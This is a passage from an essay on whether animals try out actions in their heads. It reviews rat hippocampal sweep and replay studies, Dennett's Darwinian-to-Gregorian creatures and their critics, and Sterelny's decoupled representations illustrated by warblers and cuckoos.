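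Tolman explained the difference by what the rats already knew about the task. A person asked to pick the lighter of two greys knows that brightness matters, so they look longest when the greys are similar. A rat on the jumping stand first has to discover that brightness matters and that left and right do not. A large difference in brightness catches its attention sooner, so it starts comparing the doors sooner. In a maze it has nothing like this to discover, because rats naturally expect the same path to lead to the same place.

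This explanation came after the results, but it predicts that once rats have discovered what matters, they too should hesitate more over harder choices. Minium taught six rats to tell white from black and then gave them two increasingly difficult pairs of grey and black, with long practice on each. Early in each problem, the rats hesitated more when the pair was easy, but after their performance levelled off, they hesitated more when it was difficult. This fits Tolman's account, but there were only six rats, and they all had the easiest pair first, so the effect of difficulty is hard to separate from that of experience.

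In 1948 Tolman concluded only that the hesitation showed "active selecting and comparing of stimuli". Even if he was right, a rat can compare two doors without predicting what is behind either. *The hippocampus and exploration*, a later review, credits him with the stronger view that the animal samples the outcome of each option in its memory. That view would make more sense in a maze, where two arms often look alike and the rat can learn little from looking at them about which one leads to food.

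### The schematic sowbug

In 1939 Tolman tried to predict the hesitation with a "schematic sowbug", an imaginary woodlouse whose workings he set out in diagrams. The bug has one tendency to turn towards a stimulus and a separate tendency to move towards whatever it is facing. Between two doors, it turns to one of them. If that door does not draw it forward strongly enough, it turns to the other, and it may turn several times before it moves forward. Learning changes how strongly each door draws it, so an experienced bug goes to the correct door with little hesitation.

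A device built on this plan would look back and forth as a rat does, but without working out what is behind the doors. Hesitation alone is therefore weak evidence that a rat is trying out actions in an inner model.

### Reading a position from neurons

Better evidence comes from the hippocampus, where each place cell is active mainly in one part of the surroundings, its place field. Researchers first record where each cell is active as the rat moves about. They can then work backwards from the activity to a position:

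probability of a place, given the activity ∝ probability of that activity at that place × prior probability of the place

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cell A has its field at a junction, cell B in the left arm and cell C in the right arm. Each cell fires on average twice per tenth of a second when the rat is in its field and 0.1 times when the rat is elsewhere. In one tenth of a second, B fires twice and A and C don't fire. If all three places are equally likely beforehand and the cells fire independently at random, the left arm gets a weight of 2² = 4, and the junction and the right arm each get 0.1² = 0.01. The probability of the left arm is 4 / 4.02, or 99.5 per cent.

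If a camera shows the rat at the junction, the decoded position doesn't match the rat's actual position. B may have misfired, or the rat's brain may be representing a place where the rat is not. Researchers distinguish these by checking whether many cells indicate the same place. Stray misfires would indicate unrelated places, but if the brain is representing the left arm, several cells with fields there should fire, often in the order in which a rat would pass through those fields.

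### Sweeps down each arm

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, used this method on rats at a choice point. They recorded 237 cells in three rats over four sessions in two mazes. One maze had four T-shaped junctions in a row, and the food stayed on the same side of the last junction throughout a session. The other had a single junction, and on each lap a low or high tone signalled whether the food was on the left or right.

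When a rat paused at the last junction, the decoded position swept ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other. In *On the use of cognitive maps*, Johnson (2008) reports that these sweeps lasted 0.15 seconds on average. They mostly ran ahead of the rat, so they were not simply a memory of the path it had just taken. They also favoured one arm at a time instead of spreading into both. Their direction was related to the rat's, but some ran left while the rat moved right, which suggests that they did not just reflect where it was heading.

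In the maze where the food stayed on one side, the sweeps went down both arms on early laps. Sweeps down the unrewarded arm then became rarer, and on late laps there was less sweeping overall. The rats also paused for less time. In the maze with tones, where the correct side kept changing, sweeps down both arms continued throughout the session. We would expect this pattern if rats consider both options only as long as they need to.

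But rats can also choose well without any detected sweeps. One rat ran 61 laps of the maze with tones and chose correctly on 93 per cent of them. It averaged 0.21 detected sweeps per lap, about 13 in total, so at least 48 laps had none. Comparing the two arms would take two sweeps, so the rat could have compared them on even fewer laps. The researchers recorded only 33 cells in this session, so they may have missed some sweeps.

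In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) later found that activity representing two upcoming paths alternated constantly, with each path represented for about an eighth of a second at a time. According to Nautilus' *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures*, the switches lined up with the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in the hippocampus. Johnson and Redish had not examined whether the sweeps they observed followed a regular pattern.

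These recordings are good evidence that a rat's brain can represent two possible paths before the rat takes either, but they do not show that the rat is deciding between them. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the junction but did not appear to control their choice directly. An alternation this regular could continue even when the rat has no doubt about which way to go.

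### Replay towards a remembered goal

Sweeps occur while the theta rhythm is strong, such as when a rat explores. A second kind of activity, replay, mostly occurs when a rat rests, eats or sleeps, during brief bursts of very fast oscillation called sharp-wave ripples. The cells fire in the order of a path through the maze, but much faster than the rat could run it. In an example from Johnson, replay covered a whole maze in 0.22 seconds, while a run through it took 10 to 12 seconds.

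Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for a connection between replay and where a rat goes next. Their four rats searched for liquid chocolate in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. The chocolate appeared alternately in a well the rat could not predict and in a home well that changed only from day to day. On the first 19 trials of each day, no unpredictable well was used twice, so each trip to that day's home well started from a new place.

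The researchers recorded between 103 and 250 cells at once and found 2,028 sequences that traced a continuous path, each lasting about a tenth of a second. Sequences that began away from the home well ended there more often than anywhere else. They also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even on the first 19 trials. The rats did not tend to face the home well at these moments, so the sequences did not simply extend in the direction the rat was looking. When a rat was about to go somewhere else, the sequences followed that path instead and featured the home well less.

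Because the rats had never combined these starting points and goals before, the sequences could not all be copies of earlier trips. They are therefore better evidence than the sweeps are that the brain can put together a route. They are weaker evidence that the rat was choosing between options, because a rat might replay a route before running it whether it had compared several, considered only one, or already made up its mind.

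### Replay of places where the rat does not go

An experiment published in 2021 challenges the idea that replay guides the next choice. Four rats learned a maze with eight arms, one of which held a large reward. After a rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved without warning to another arm, which the rat had to find. On every trial the rat had to wait in the central area before choosing an arm, which gave it time to replay the possibilities.

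While the rats searched for the new goal, about 20 per cent of their replays of distant arms represented the previous goal, counting only trials when they had not just been there and were not about to go there. Random replay would have given 12.5 per cent. Replay favoured the arm a rat was about to choose in only two of the four rats, and only slightly. After the rats had found the new goal and kept returning to it, they still replayed the previous goal most.

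The rats were no less likely to visit the old goal after replaying it, which suggests that they were not replaying it in order to reject it. Before choosing a wrong arm, three rats replayed the correct arm about as often as before a right choice, and the fourth replayed it more often, so a lack of replay does not explain their mistakes.

The researchers concluded that replay preserves memories, especially of places that have often been rewarding or that the rat has not visited lately. They explained Pfeiffer and Foster's results the same way, arguing that the home well appeared in replay because the rat had found chocolate there many times. In the eight-arm maze, replay of the current goal also increased as the rat collected more rewards there.

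This plausibly explains the frequent replay of the home well, but not why Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences matched the rat's next path when it was going somewhere else. The tasks also differed in that rats in the eight-arm maze knew the way to every arm and had to remember only which one to choose, while rats in the open arena had to find a new route home each time. Replay might help a rat find a route even if it doesn't help the rat choose a destination.

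The researchers said that planning might also happen during theta activity. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, a study of how rats learn a new goal, gives this idea little support, at least for that task. It found that ripples quickly came to represent the goal, without theta sequences directed towards it.

### Open and closed routes

Pfeiffer and Foster did not know whether replay could produce routes round barriers, the kind of problem that distinguishes a model from stored predictions. In 2022 John Widloski and David Foster reported that when they moved the barriers in an arena, replay sequences went round them in their new positions, although the place fields as a whole stayed much the same.

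Place fields do not seem to record which routes are open. In another experiment, rats moved between four identical boxes connected by doors that the experimenters could lock. The rats behaved as if they knew which boxes they could reach from each one, but locking doors did not change how their place cells fired. So a brain could keep the same map of places and store the open connections elsewhere, perhaps in the links that determine which cells fire next in a sequence.

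Rerouted replay shows that the sequences reflect the current layout. If the first replay after a rat met a new barrier already took another route, that would be stronger evidence of working out consequences, because later replays might just repeat detours the rat had run in the meantime.

### Does anything evaluate the outcomes?

Place cells mainly represent location, so a sweep that reaches a food box does not by itself indicate whether the food is worth having. Inner trial also requires something that turns the predicted outcome into a reason to go or stay away. Other experiments have found that replay of rewarded places can activate neurons in brain regions that respond to reward. In one of them, however, the amount of this activity did not predict how well the rat performed on a given trial.

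The rat may also evaluate a route well before it chooses. Pfeiffer and Foster speculate that a sequence could attach values to the places along a route, and that the rat could use these values later as it reached each place. On this account, the rat would use a model while replaying the route and stored values while running it. An observer at the junction would not see the rat deliberate, but it would still have tried out the route internally if it had worked out during the replay where the route led and the result changed what it did later.

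A result from Jadhav, Redish and their colleagues fits this idea. When more ripples occurred while a rat was at the reward site, it hesitated less at the junction afterwards, perhaps because replay had already evaluated some of the options. A result from the eight-arm maze is evidence against the idea. Those rats stopped favouring an old goal within a few trials but went on replaying it through the next two changes of goal. If replay had been updating the values behind their choices, their replay and their choices should have changed together.

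The evidence that rats evaluate candidate paths is thus much weaker than the evidence that they represent them. Researchers can decode where a sweep goes, but they have not shown that the rat assigns a value to its result and compares that value with another.

### Does a sweep decide the choice?

A sweep might cause a rat's choice, or it might reflect one it has already made. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that while a rat was still on the stem shared by the two routes, activity in both regions predicted whether it would go left or right, so a sweep at the junction could come after the choice.

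Some causal evidence comes from rats with a damaged hippocampus. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, gave rats a task in which the reward's location changed from time to time. Rats with the damage chose less accurately. Intact rats hesitated more before they had found the reward than on later trials, but the damaged rats did not show this difference. In a simple visual discrimination task, the damage did not affect hesitation. Looking back and forth may therefore depend on different processes in the two tasks, and Tolman's rats on the jumping stand may have been comparing stimuli, as he described.

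Other results limit how much of a rat's flexibility one can attribute to sweeps and replay. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* found that animals whose hippocampus was not working could still take new routes to a goal that stayed in the same place. Pfeiffer and Foster cite an experiment in which interrupting ripples in awake rats with electrical stimulation impaired their use of recent events but not their memory for fixed places. Rats may thus need the hippocampus mainly when the goal or other relevant facts have changed recently.

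Interrupting a ripple removes all its effects, including any role in storing memories. If a rat then chooses badly, it may have lost a memory rather than a prediction. Changing what a sweep represents, without stopping it, would test more directly whether the prediction determines the choice.

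## Dennett's Popperian creatures

Recordings from the hippocampus show that a rat can represent a path before taking it, but they reveal much less about how the rat selects one path over another. Daniel Dennett started from selection, arguing in his 1975 essay on the law of effect that any adequate psychology has to include a process that selects among trials. He added that this process can take place inside the animal.

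### Explaining intelligence without assuming it

A theory that explains how people solve problems by saying that a clever part of the brain solves them explains nothing, because we still have to ask how that part does it. In the version of the essay reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett therefore requires that the most basic parts in a psychological theory do nothing that takes intelligence.

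Natural selection meets this requirement, because organisms vary without foresight and the less successful ones die out. The law of effect also meets it, with actions in place of organisms. But the law of effect works only on actions an animal has already performed, while people, and even monkeys, often think out a good course of action that has never earned them a reward.

Dennett's solution is to apply selection again, this time inside the animal:

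1. Start with creatures that learn only by performing actions. Some mutants among them also have what Dennett calls an inner environment, which is any region inside the creature that can make a potential action more or less likely before the creature performs it.
2. These inner environments differ. Some favour bad actions, some make no difference, and a few mostly favour good ones.
3. Creatures with the helpful kind learn faster and run fewer risks, so they survive more often.
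4. Natural selection therefore spreads creatures with a useful selector inside them, although no intelligence designed it.

The inner selector sorts potential actions by some physical feature of the wiring that would produce them, so it does not have to understand anything. This sorting helps the creature only if wiring with that feature usually has the same effect on behaviour.

Dennett's definition of an inner environment does not require prediction. A region that suppresses eating whenever a certain smell arrives would qualify, even if nothing in the animal represents the consequences of eating.

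Dennett also made the broader claim that all learning works by generating candidates and testing them. He argued that to learn is to acquire a new design, and that picking out that design from all the others takes information. If a programmer supplies all that information by rewriting a program, the program has not learned anything. Many sophisticated programs follow fixed steps without generating or testing candidates, but Dennett attributed their abilities to an earlier process of design.

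Godfrey-Smith offers a counterexample, classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Suppose one neuron responds to a bell, another responds to food, and both connect to a third that makes a dog salivate. At first, only the food neuron can make the third one fire. Each time the bell and the food come together, the bell neuron and the third neuron fire at about the same time, which strengthens the connection between them. Eventually the bell alone makes the dog salivate.

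The dog has learned something useful without trying out any alternatives. Natural selection may have produced the learning mechanism, and Godfrey-Smith agrees with Dennett that selection comes first in that sense. But the learning is not a process of selection, so Dennett's larger claim seems too strong. His argument that selection can take place inside an animal does not depend on that claim.

### Popper and Campbell

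Dennett wrote that the advantage of an inner environment is that it "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper. Godfrey-Smith traces the phrase to a lecture Popper gave at Cambridge in 1977, but Dennett's essay, first published in 1975, seems to quote it already.

Popper held that science advances by conjectures and refutations. As the Principia Cybernetica Web explains, he required every scientific theory to be falsifiable, which makes it able to undergo selection. A scientist usually finds out that a theory is false by doing an experiment in the world, and survives the theory's failure. A Popperian creature instead tests its options inside itself, so the test is only as good as the creature's information about the world.

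In a 1960 paper on "blind variation and selective retention", the psychologist Donald Campbell applied the idea of selection to all kinds of knowledge. "Blind" here means that new ideas arise without foreknowledge of which ones will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, Campbell coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974 for this way of studying knowledge. He also ranked the processes by which organisms gain knowledge, and Gary Cziko discusses in *Without Miracles* the place of thought in that ranking as a substitute for trial and error.

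Campbell claimed that blind variation and selective retention are fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". Philosophers and psychologists argued about this claim for the next half century, according to *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021). Cziko discusses the worry that the claim may be true by definition. If someone solves a puzzle directly from what they already know, a defender of the claim can reply that the solver's knowledge did not genuinely increase. Dennett's reply about programs that follow fixed steps has a similar weakness.

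Trying out actions internally doesn't require blind variation. A driver who compares three familiar routes before setting out does this, although none of the routes came up at random.

### Four creatures and a poisonous berry

Dennett introduced his ranking, which he calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and revised it in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). The tower has four floors, and the creatures on each floor are a subset of those on the floor below. Dennett admits that it is "outrageously oversimplified" and says that its floors probably do not correspond to clear periods in the history of life.

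The floors are easiest to compare on a single problem, such as whether to eat a red berry that is new to the area and may be poisonous.

**Darwinian creatures** have fixed behaviour. No individual learns, and the population improves only through natural selection. Suppose 1,000 of them live near the berries, 100 were born with a dislike of red food, and the berries kill half of those that eat them. The other 900 eat the berries and 450 die, so the share of the population that refuses them rises from 10 to 18 per cent. If their offspring inherit the dislike and the berries remain as deadly, the share rises to 31 per cent after the next generation has fed.

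**Skinnerian creatures**, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can also learn during their own lives. If one eats a berry and feels ill, it becomes less likely to eat another. It has to survive the first berry to learn this. It also needs the right reinforcers from birth, because if nausea encouraged it to eat more, it would soon die.

**Popperian creatures** can reject the berry without trying it first. Dennett says they survive because their first moves are better than chance, whereas many Skinnerian creatures survive because their first moves are lucky. A Popperian creature might refuse to eat because the berry smells like something that once made it sick, or because it has worked out what would happen if it ate the berry.

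**Gregorian creatures**, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have designed. Gregory's example is a pair of scissors, which makes its owner more capable even though the owner didn't invent it. Words are the most important of these tools. Someone can tell a Gregorian creature that red berries are poisonous, so that it doesn't need to test them, or teach it a better test, such as touching an unknown berry to its lip and waiting.

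### What the inner environment must contain

An inner test is useless unless it contains information about the outside world. Suppose an animal comes across 100 unfamiliar foods, 20 of them poisonous. If it flips a coin to decide whether to eat each one, it will eat about 50, about 10 of them poisonous. That is still one in five, so its meals are no safer. Now suppose 18 of the poisonous foods and 8 of the safe ones share a certain smell. If the animal refuses everything with that smell, it will eat 74 foods, only 2 of them poisonous.

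The second animal does better because the smell carries information about poison, but it also goes without 8 safe foods. Dennett accepts errors of this kind. Infants who have just learned to crawl, for example, have never fallen, but they will not cross a sheet of glass over a drop even when their mother beckons. The glass would hold them, but an inherited fear of drops is still useful.

Dennett compares the inner environment to a flight simulator, in which pilots can make mistakes without crashing. But he warns against taking the comparison too literally. A creature wondering whether to touch a hot stove needs only information about what the stove would do, in a form that can affect its choice, not a little hot stove in its head. Dennett thinks a pilot who learned from a book would be Popperian too, though the book might teach less well than a simulator.

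Here Dennett asks for less than Craik, whose small-scale model has to work in the same way as the thing it represents. A book about flying wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't work like an aeroplane.

The example of the book also leaves open whether the book gives only rules, such as "do not raise the nose at low speed", or explains that raising the nose at low speed makes the wings lose lift. Both would prevent crashes, but only the explanation would let a pilot work out what would happen in a situation that the book does not mention.

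*In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (Dennett, 2001) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which a robot writes a play. If the robot's maker stored the finished text in its memory, the maker is the author and the robot only delivers the play. If the maker instead gave it a stock of memories and a desire to write, and the robot put together scenes and discarded most of them, the robot did much of the work itself.

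Similarly, an infant who stops at the glass relies on the results of tests its ancestors went through, and a rat that refuses a food that once made it sick relies on the result of its own earlier meal. Neither has to run a new test, but an animal that works out what a particular berry would do to it is running one.

### A low bar and a high bar

Dennett does not make clear how much an animal has to do to count as Popperian. In *Kinds of Minds*, he includes mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and even many invertebrates. He says these animals use general information from their surroundings to sort their options before they act. He suspects that if any animals learn only by blind trial and error, they are simple invertebrates.

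Dennett presents latent learning as one example of animals trying out actions in their heads, but the maze experiments do not show that the rats compared actions.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that Dennett "mishandles his own hierarchy" by requiring so little of Popperian creatures. If any filtering of first actions by experience is enough, then classical conditioning is enough. For example, a dog that has learned that a buzz comes before a sting pulls back from a buzzing flower it has never touched. Information from its surroundings has filtered its first action towards the flower, so the dog would be Popperian. Yet it may have learned this by a simpler process than the one that defines Skinnerian creatures, in which case the Popperian level would not belong above the Skinnerian one.

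This argument is convincing. Godfrey-Smith's other reason is that the tower is supposed to rank ways of generating and testing. He argues that an animal has moved the test inside only if something within it assesses the consequences of its options; otherwise, it has only found another way of shaping its behaviour.

Dennett could reply that his 1975 account allows an inner selector to sort options by any feature that goes with good results, and that nausea is such a feature. This reply works for an animal that has several options and drops the one that feels bad. But the dog may have had no options to sort, since the buzz could simply have made it retreat. Godfrey-Smith's second reason therefore excludes the dog more clearly than it excludes an animal that ranks its options by feeling, because that animal does select, although it doesn't predict.

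Dennett has some reason to require little of a Popperian creature. He describes his creatures by what they can do, and expects different animals to do it by different mechanisms. He says they need not ask themselves any questions, only behave as if they had. An animal's survival depends more on whether it avoids poison than on how it does so. But "Popperian" then names an advantage, which two animals can share even if only one of them predicts anything.

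Other philosophers understand the term in the more demanding sense. *Some different ways to think*, for example, describes Popperian creatures as able to learn "by trying things out in their heads".

### From a tower to a network

Godfrey-Smith also questions the order of the floors. He adds Humean creatures, which learn by classical conditioning, and places them between the Darwinian and the Skinnerian ones. He relies on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. If one takes the review at face value, every animal that can learn from reward can also learn by classical conditioning, but some animals, such as the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* with its 302 neurons, can learn only by classical conditioning.

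The difference makes sense, because learning from reward is harder to build. Classical conditioning only requires the connection between two neurons to strengthen when both are active together. To learn from reward, an animal also has to register what followed its action and use this to change what it does later.

Godfrey-Smith describes several abilities above the Skinnerian floor. He finds no single order among them, and an animal may have some without the others.

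| Creature | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carnapian | uses abstract relations | bees trained to choose the larger of two objects choose the larger of a new pair |
| Pearlian | reasons about causes and its own interventions | two-year-old children who work out how to produce an effect they have only watched |
| Mimetic | copies what others do | red-footed tortoises and stingrays |
| Tolmanian | uses maps | rats and honeybees |
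| Popperian | tests actions internally | people, and possibly some other mammals and birds |

Bees may be able to map, copy and use abstract relations without much idea of cause. Octopuses may be able to map, and possibly to copy, with little use for abstraction. Godfrey-Smith offers these combinations as possibilities, since it is hard to show that an animal lacks an ability. He also accepts that researchers may find that one change underlies several of the abilities.

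This problem is greatest for Dennett's top floor. Learning from others does not have to come after inner testing, since tortoises can copy and may not test anything internally. In a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, simple copying can spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right behaviour gives an animal a benefit of 10 and that finding it by trial and error reduces that benefit by 3, leaving 7. A rare copier among such learners gets nearly 10. As copiers become more common, they more often copy one another's outdated behaviour, until they too get only 7. The two kinds can then coexist, and neither needs to test actions internally.

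Godfrey-Smith thinks an animal could become Popperian by building on one or more of the other abilities. He thinks the most natural route starts from an understanding of causes, because an animal that knows what its interventions would do is close to being able to test them. But he leaves open whether an animal can understand causes without inner tests, or run inner tests without a rich idea of cause. He regards Köhler's "insight" as a mixture of these abilities, not a separate kind of thinking.

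### Dennett's later view

Dennett returned to the ranking in 2018, in a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, who had pointed out that it is not obvious how small changes to existing abilities could produce a mind as different as a human one. Dennett admitted that he had said too little about how evolution could lead from one kind of creature to the next, and sketched an answer for the step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures.

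Dennett deliberately caricatures a Skinnerian creature as a lazy person who tries every option instead of looking first, and a Popperian creature as a careful person who builds a model and tests it before acting. Real animals don't understand what they are doing as either person would. Dennett compares his descriptions to an engineer's specifications, which define what a device should do but not how it works.

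Between the two caricatures, Dennett places creatures whose learning mechanisms contain hints about the world, which make some lessons easier for them than others. An extreme case is the Garcia effect, in which a rat learns to avoid a food after a single illness. A rat without this mechanism would need several bad meals to learn the same thing.

Dennett asks whether this makes the rat Popperian. He says the rat's mechanism has a Popperian purpose but is "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". The mechanism is easy to trick because it relies on the smell. An experimenter who injects a rat with a drug after a meal can put the rat off a harmless food.

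In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett used the same rat to illustrate how Popperian creatures filter their options. By 2018, he treated it as an intermediate case, which brings him closer to Godfrey-Smith's view. But he did not fully accept the high bar, because he still suggested that rudimentary Popperian creatures rank their options by the feelings each one arouses.

The rat is hard to place because its refusal of the food fits three descriptions. One could say that illness punished the rat for eating, which would make its learning Skinnerian, or that the taste now predicts nausea, which would make the learning Humean. One could also say that an inner filter now removes an option.

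Dennett adds that quick feelings can interfere with inner tests. Some thinkers reject a hypothesis without examining it because it "smacks of teleology". He suggests that, to be creative, people may need to tolerate such a reaction long enough to test the idea properly.

### A weak and a strong criterion

One can reconstruct two criteria for a Popperian creature from Dennett's texts. An agent meets the weak criterion if internal information keeps it from some bad actions, so that its first choices in a new situation are better than chance. An agent meets the strong criterion, the only one of the two that requires inner trial, if it predicts an action's result, assesses that result, and performs or rejects the action on that basis.

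Evidence for the weak criterion is fairly easy to get. An experimenter could make some rats ill after a meal and then offer all the rats a new food that smells similar. If the rats that had been ill refuse it more often, something they learned has filtered their first response to it.

To test for the strong criterion, the experimenter must change an action's outcome without changing the action or its surroundings. Suppose an animal has learned that pressing a lever opens a closed compartment, which has always held red berries. It then becomes ill after eating red berries somewhere else. The experimenter first offers it a berry, then lets it press the lever with the compartment locked, so that it learns nothing new. Finally, the experimenter replaces the berries with nuts while the animal watches, closes the compartment, and gives the animal another chance to press.

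| What controls the choice | Berry offered directly | Lever after the illness | Lever after nuts replace the berries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter for the smell and look of berries | refuses | presses as before | presses as before |
| A stored link from the lever to berries | refuses | stops pressing | still does not press |
| A prediction of what the lever will now release | refuses | stops pressing | presses again |

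All three animals refuse the berry, so refusing it shows only that an animal meets the weak criterion. The filter has no effect on the lever, because the animal has no berries to see or smell. The filter is tied to one response to one kind of object, whereas what Kim Sterelny calls a decoupled representation can serve many responses.

An animal with the stored link does better, but, as in the devaluation experiments, it may simply dislike a lever that reminds it of the food. Moderately trained rats press less for a food that has made them ill, which could be due to this dislike or to a prediction of what the lever will now release, and the last test distinguishes between these explanations.

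That test needs a control, because seeing nuts might excite a hungry animal so much that it presses any lever nearby. The experimenter should train a second group with a lever that opens a different compartment, and let these animals watch the same replacement. If both groups press more, the nuts have excited them. If only the first group does, the lever's outcome is affecting the choice.

An animal that acts against a bad feeling can provide further evidence. Suppose only a fruit's peel gives off the smell that repels it, and it has learned separately that the flesh is safe and that it can remove the peel. If it peels and eats the fruit at the first opportunity, even though the smell still repels it, a prediction has probably outweighed the filter. This must happen at the first opportunity because repeated exposure could make the smell less repellent.

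Evidence from inside the agent can also separate the two criteria. A signal that blocks an action is enough to meet the weak criterion. Testing the strong criterion requires the same kind of interference as testing Craik's. If an investigator changed the animal's prediction from berries to nuts, the animal should press the lever.

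## Sterelny's decoupled representations

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the Australian philosopher Kim Sterelny tried to explain how internal states that control a single response could evolve into states that an animal can use for many. A filter that makes an animal refuse red berries, for example, controls only that response and has no effect on whether the animal presses a lever that releases them. According to Browne's *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, Sterelny's evolutionary sequence is meant to hold for any lineage that becomes highly intelligent, not just the human one.

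### The warbler and the cuckoo

Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers. The cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out, so a warbler that keeps the cuckoo's egg usually loses its own brood. Sterelny uses the warbler to illustrate only the middle of his sequence, but it can also illustrate the beginning and the end.

The sequence starts with a detection system, in which one signal triggers one response. An early warbler, for example, might throw out any egg of the wrong colour. This mechanism needs few resources, and it works as long as cuckoo eggs look different. Sterelny calls such surroundings informationally transparent, because a simple cue reliably matches what matters to the animal. In translucent surroundings, cues are less reliable. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, explains that Sterelny calls surroundings hostile when other organisms make cues less reliable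 by deception. Cuckoos whose eggs happen to resemble the warbler's leave more offspring, so over time it becomes harder to tell from an egg's colour which species laid it.

A warbler can respond by robust tracking, which means using several cues to follow one feature of the world. Real warblers take account of an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest, so a cuckoo has to get all of these right to fool them.

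Some invented numbers show the benefit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nests contain a cuckoo's egg. A single cue is present in 80 per cent of those nests and, by accident, in 10 per cent of the others. Warblers that rely on it throw out an egg in 40 nests with a cuckoo's egg and 95 without, so they are right 30 per cent of the time. Now suppose there are three such cues, independent of one another, and warblers act when at least two are present:

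chance of acting, with a cuckoo's egg: 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 0.90

chance of acting, without one: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 0.03

They act in about 45 nests with a cuckoo's egg and 27 without, so they are right 63 per cent of the time when they act. They also miss 5 cuckoo eggs instead of 10.

The benefit depends on how common cuckoos are. If they had laid in 500 of the nests, the single cue would already be right 89 per cent of the time. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, argues that Sterelny's account, in its full generality, commits the base-rate fallacy of judging a signal by its error rates while ignoring how common the signalled thing is. The account goes wrong, he says, when a tracking state is tightly linked to a behaviour. He thinks it can be defended for states with looser links, given a suitable evolutionary model and notion of reliability.

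In the formal model of *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, the best amount of resources to put into telling two situations apart also depends on the combined harm from both kinds of error. For a warbler, these errors are raising a cuckoo and throwing out its own egg. Sterelny likewise expects better tracking to evolve only where its benefits to an animal outweigh its drawbacks.

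The warbler described so far can respond in only one way to what it has detected. Sterelny uses the term response breadth for the ability to respond in different ways to the same registered fact. A warbler that has registered a cuckoo's visit might throw out an egg, abandon the nest or just watch more closely. Sterelny credits an animal that has both robust tracking and response breadth with decoupled representations. *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World* (Stich, 2004) quotes his definition of these as internal states that track aspects of the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors", so the warbler may even store the fact without acting on it.

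Deception can favour this step as well, because it changes which response is best. If cuckoo eggs become almost perfect copies of a warbler's, a warbler that throws out suspicious eggs will often throw out its own, and it may do better to guard the nest or start another. A bird that can use the information only to throw out an egg cannot switch to these other responses.

### Considering a response without making it

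To work out what would happen if it threw out the odd egg, the warbler has to activate the state that represents the egg as a cuckoo's and keep that state active while it predicts the result. In a bird with only a detection system, activating that state triggers the throwing, so the bird throws the egg out before any prediction could affect the choice.

A brake on the bird's muscles would let the state stay active without the movement, but only by partly decoupling the state from the response. The state would no longer trigger the response by itself, because something else would determine when the brake comes off. Dennett's Popperian creatures need at least this degree of decoupling to reject an action because of its predicted result.

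### Millikan, Gärdenfors and Grush

Stich writes that nobody before Sterelny had clearly distinguished decoupled representations from states whose function is to control particular behaviours. The philosopher Ruth Millikan had come close with what she calls pushmi-pullyu representations, signs that describe and direct at once. The blog post *Decoupled Representation* (2005) gives the example of ants that carry a corpse out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, a product of decay. The ant has no separate state for "there is a corpse here" that it could combine with some other aim.

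Millikan is interested in how one state can do the two jobs that beliefs and desires do separately in people. Her distinction also explains how Guthrie's problem arises. An ant cannot be left buried in thought, because its state already includes the instruction, but an animal whose descriptions are separate from its instructions needs something more, such as a desire, before it acts.

The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors classifies representations by their tie to a stimulus, whereas Sterelny looks at their tie to a response. A cued representation stands for something that is present or that a recent situation has brought to mind. A detached representation depends on neither. A warbler that looks at a strange egg and can respond in five ways has a representation that is decoupled in Sterelny's sense but cued in Gärdenfors's. Other writers blur the two ideas. For example, *A role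 for representations in inflexible behavior* lists Sterelny among those who require a representation to be independent of specific stimuli. Inner trial involves both kinds of independence, since the predicted result of an action cannot yet be perceived.

The philosopher Rick Grush adds a process that uses an emulator, a circuit that receives a copy of a command to the muscles and predicts the sensory feedback from carrying it out. During a movement, the emulator can correct for slow feedback. If the brain holds back the movement and runs the emulator without sensory input, it produces imagery of an action that the animal does not perform. A stored fact about cuckoos does not produce such imagery. But an emulator for reaching may be useless for any other purpose, and running one is not the same as choosing between its predictions.

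### Many uses without a trial

Decoupling is not sufficient for inner trial. A warbler could store the fact that a cuckoo has visited and respond by fixed rules, abandoning the nest early in the season, throwing out the odd egg late in the season, and staying to guard if the cuckoo is still near. The bird would then use one stored fact to guide three actions without predicting the result of any of them.

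In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) imagines a similar case, in which a rat that hears a bell presses a lever if it is hungry but pulls a chain if it is thirsty. The sound of the bell alone does not determine what the rat does, so Papineau counts the rat's representation of it as decoupled. The rat must also have registered which response produces which outcome, but it need not compare pressing with pulling.

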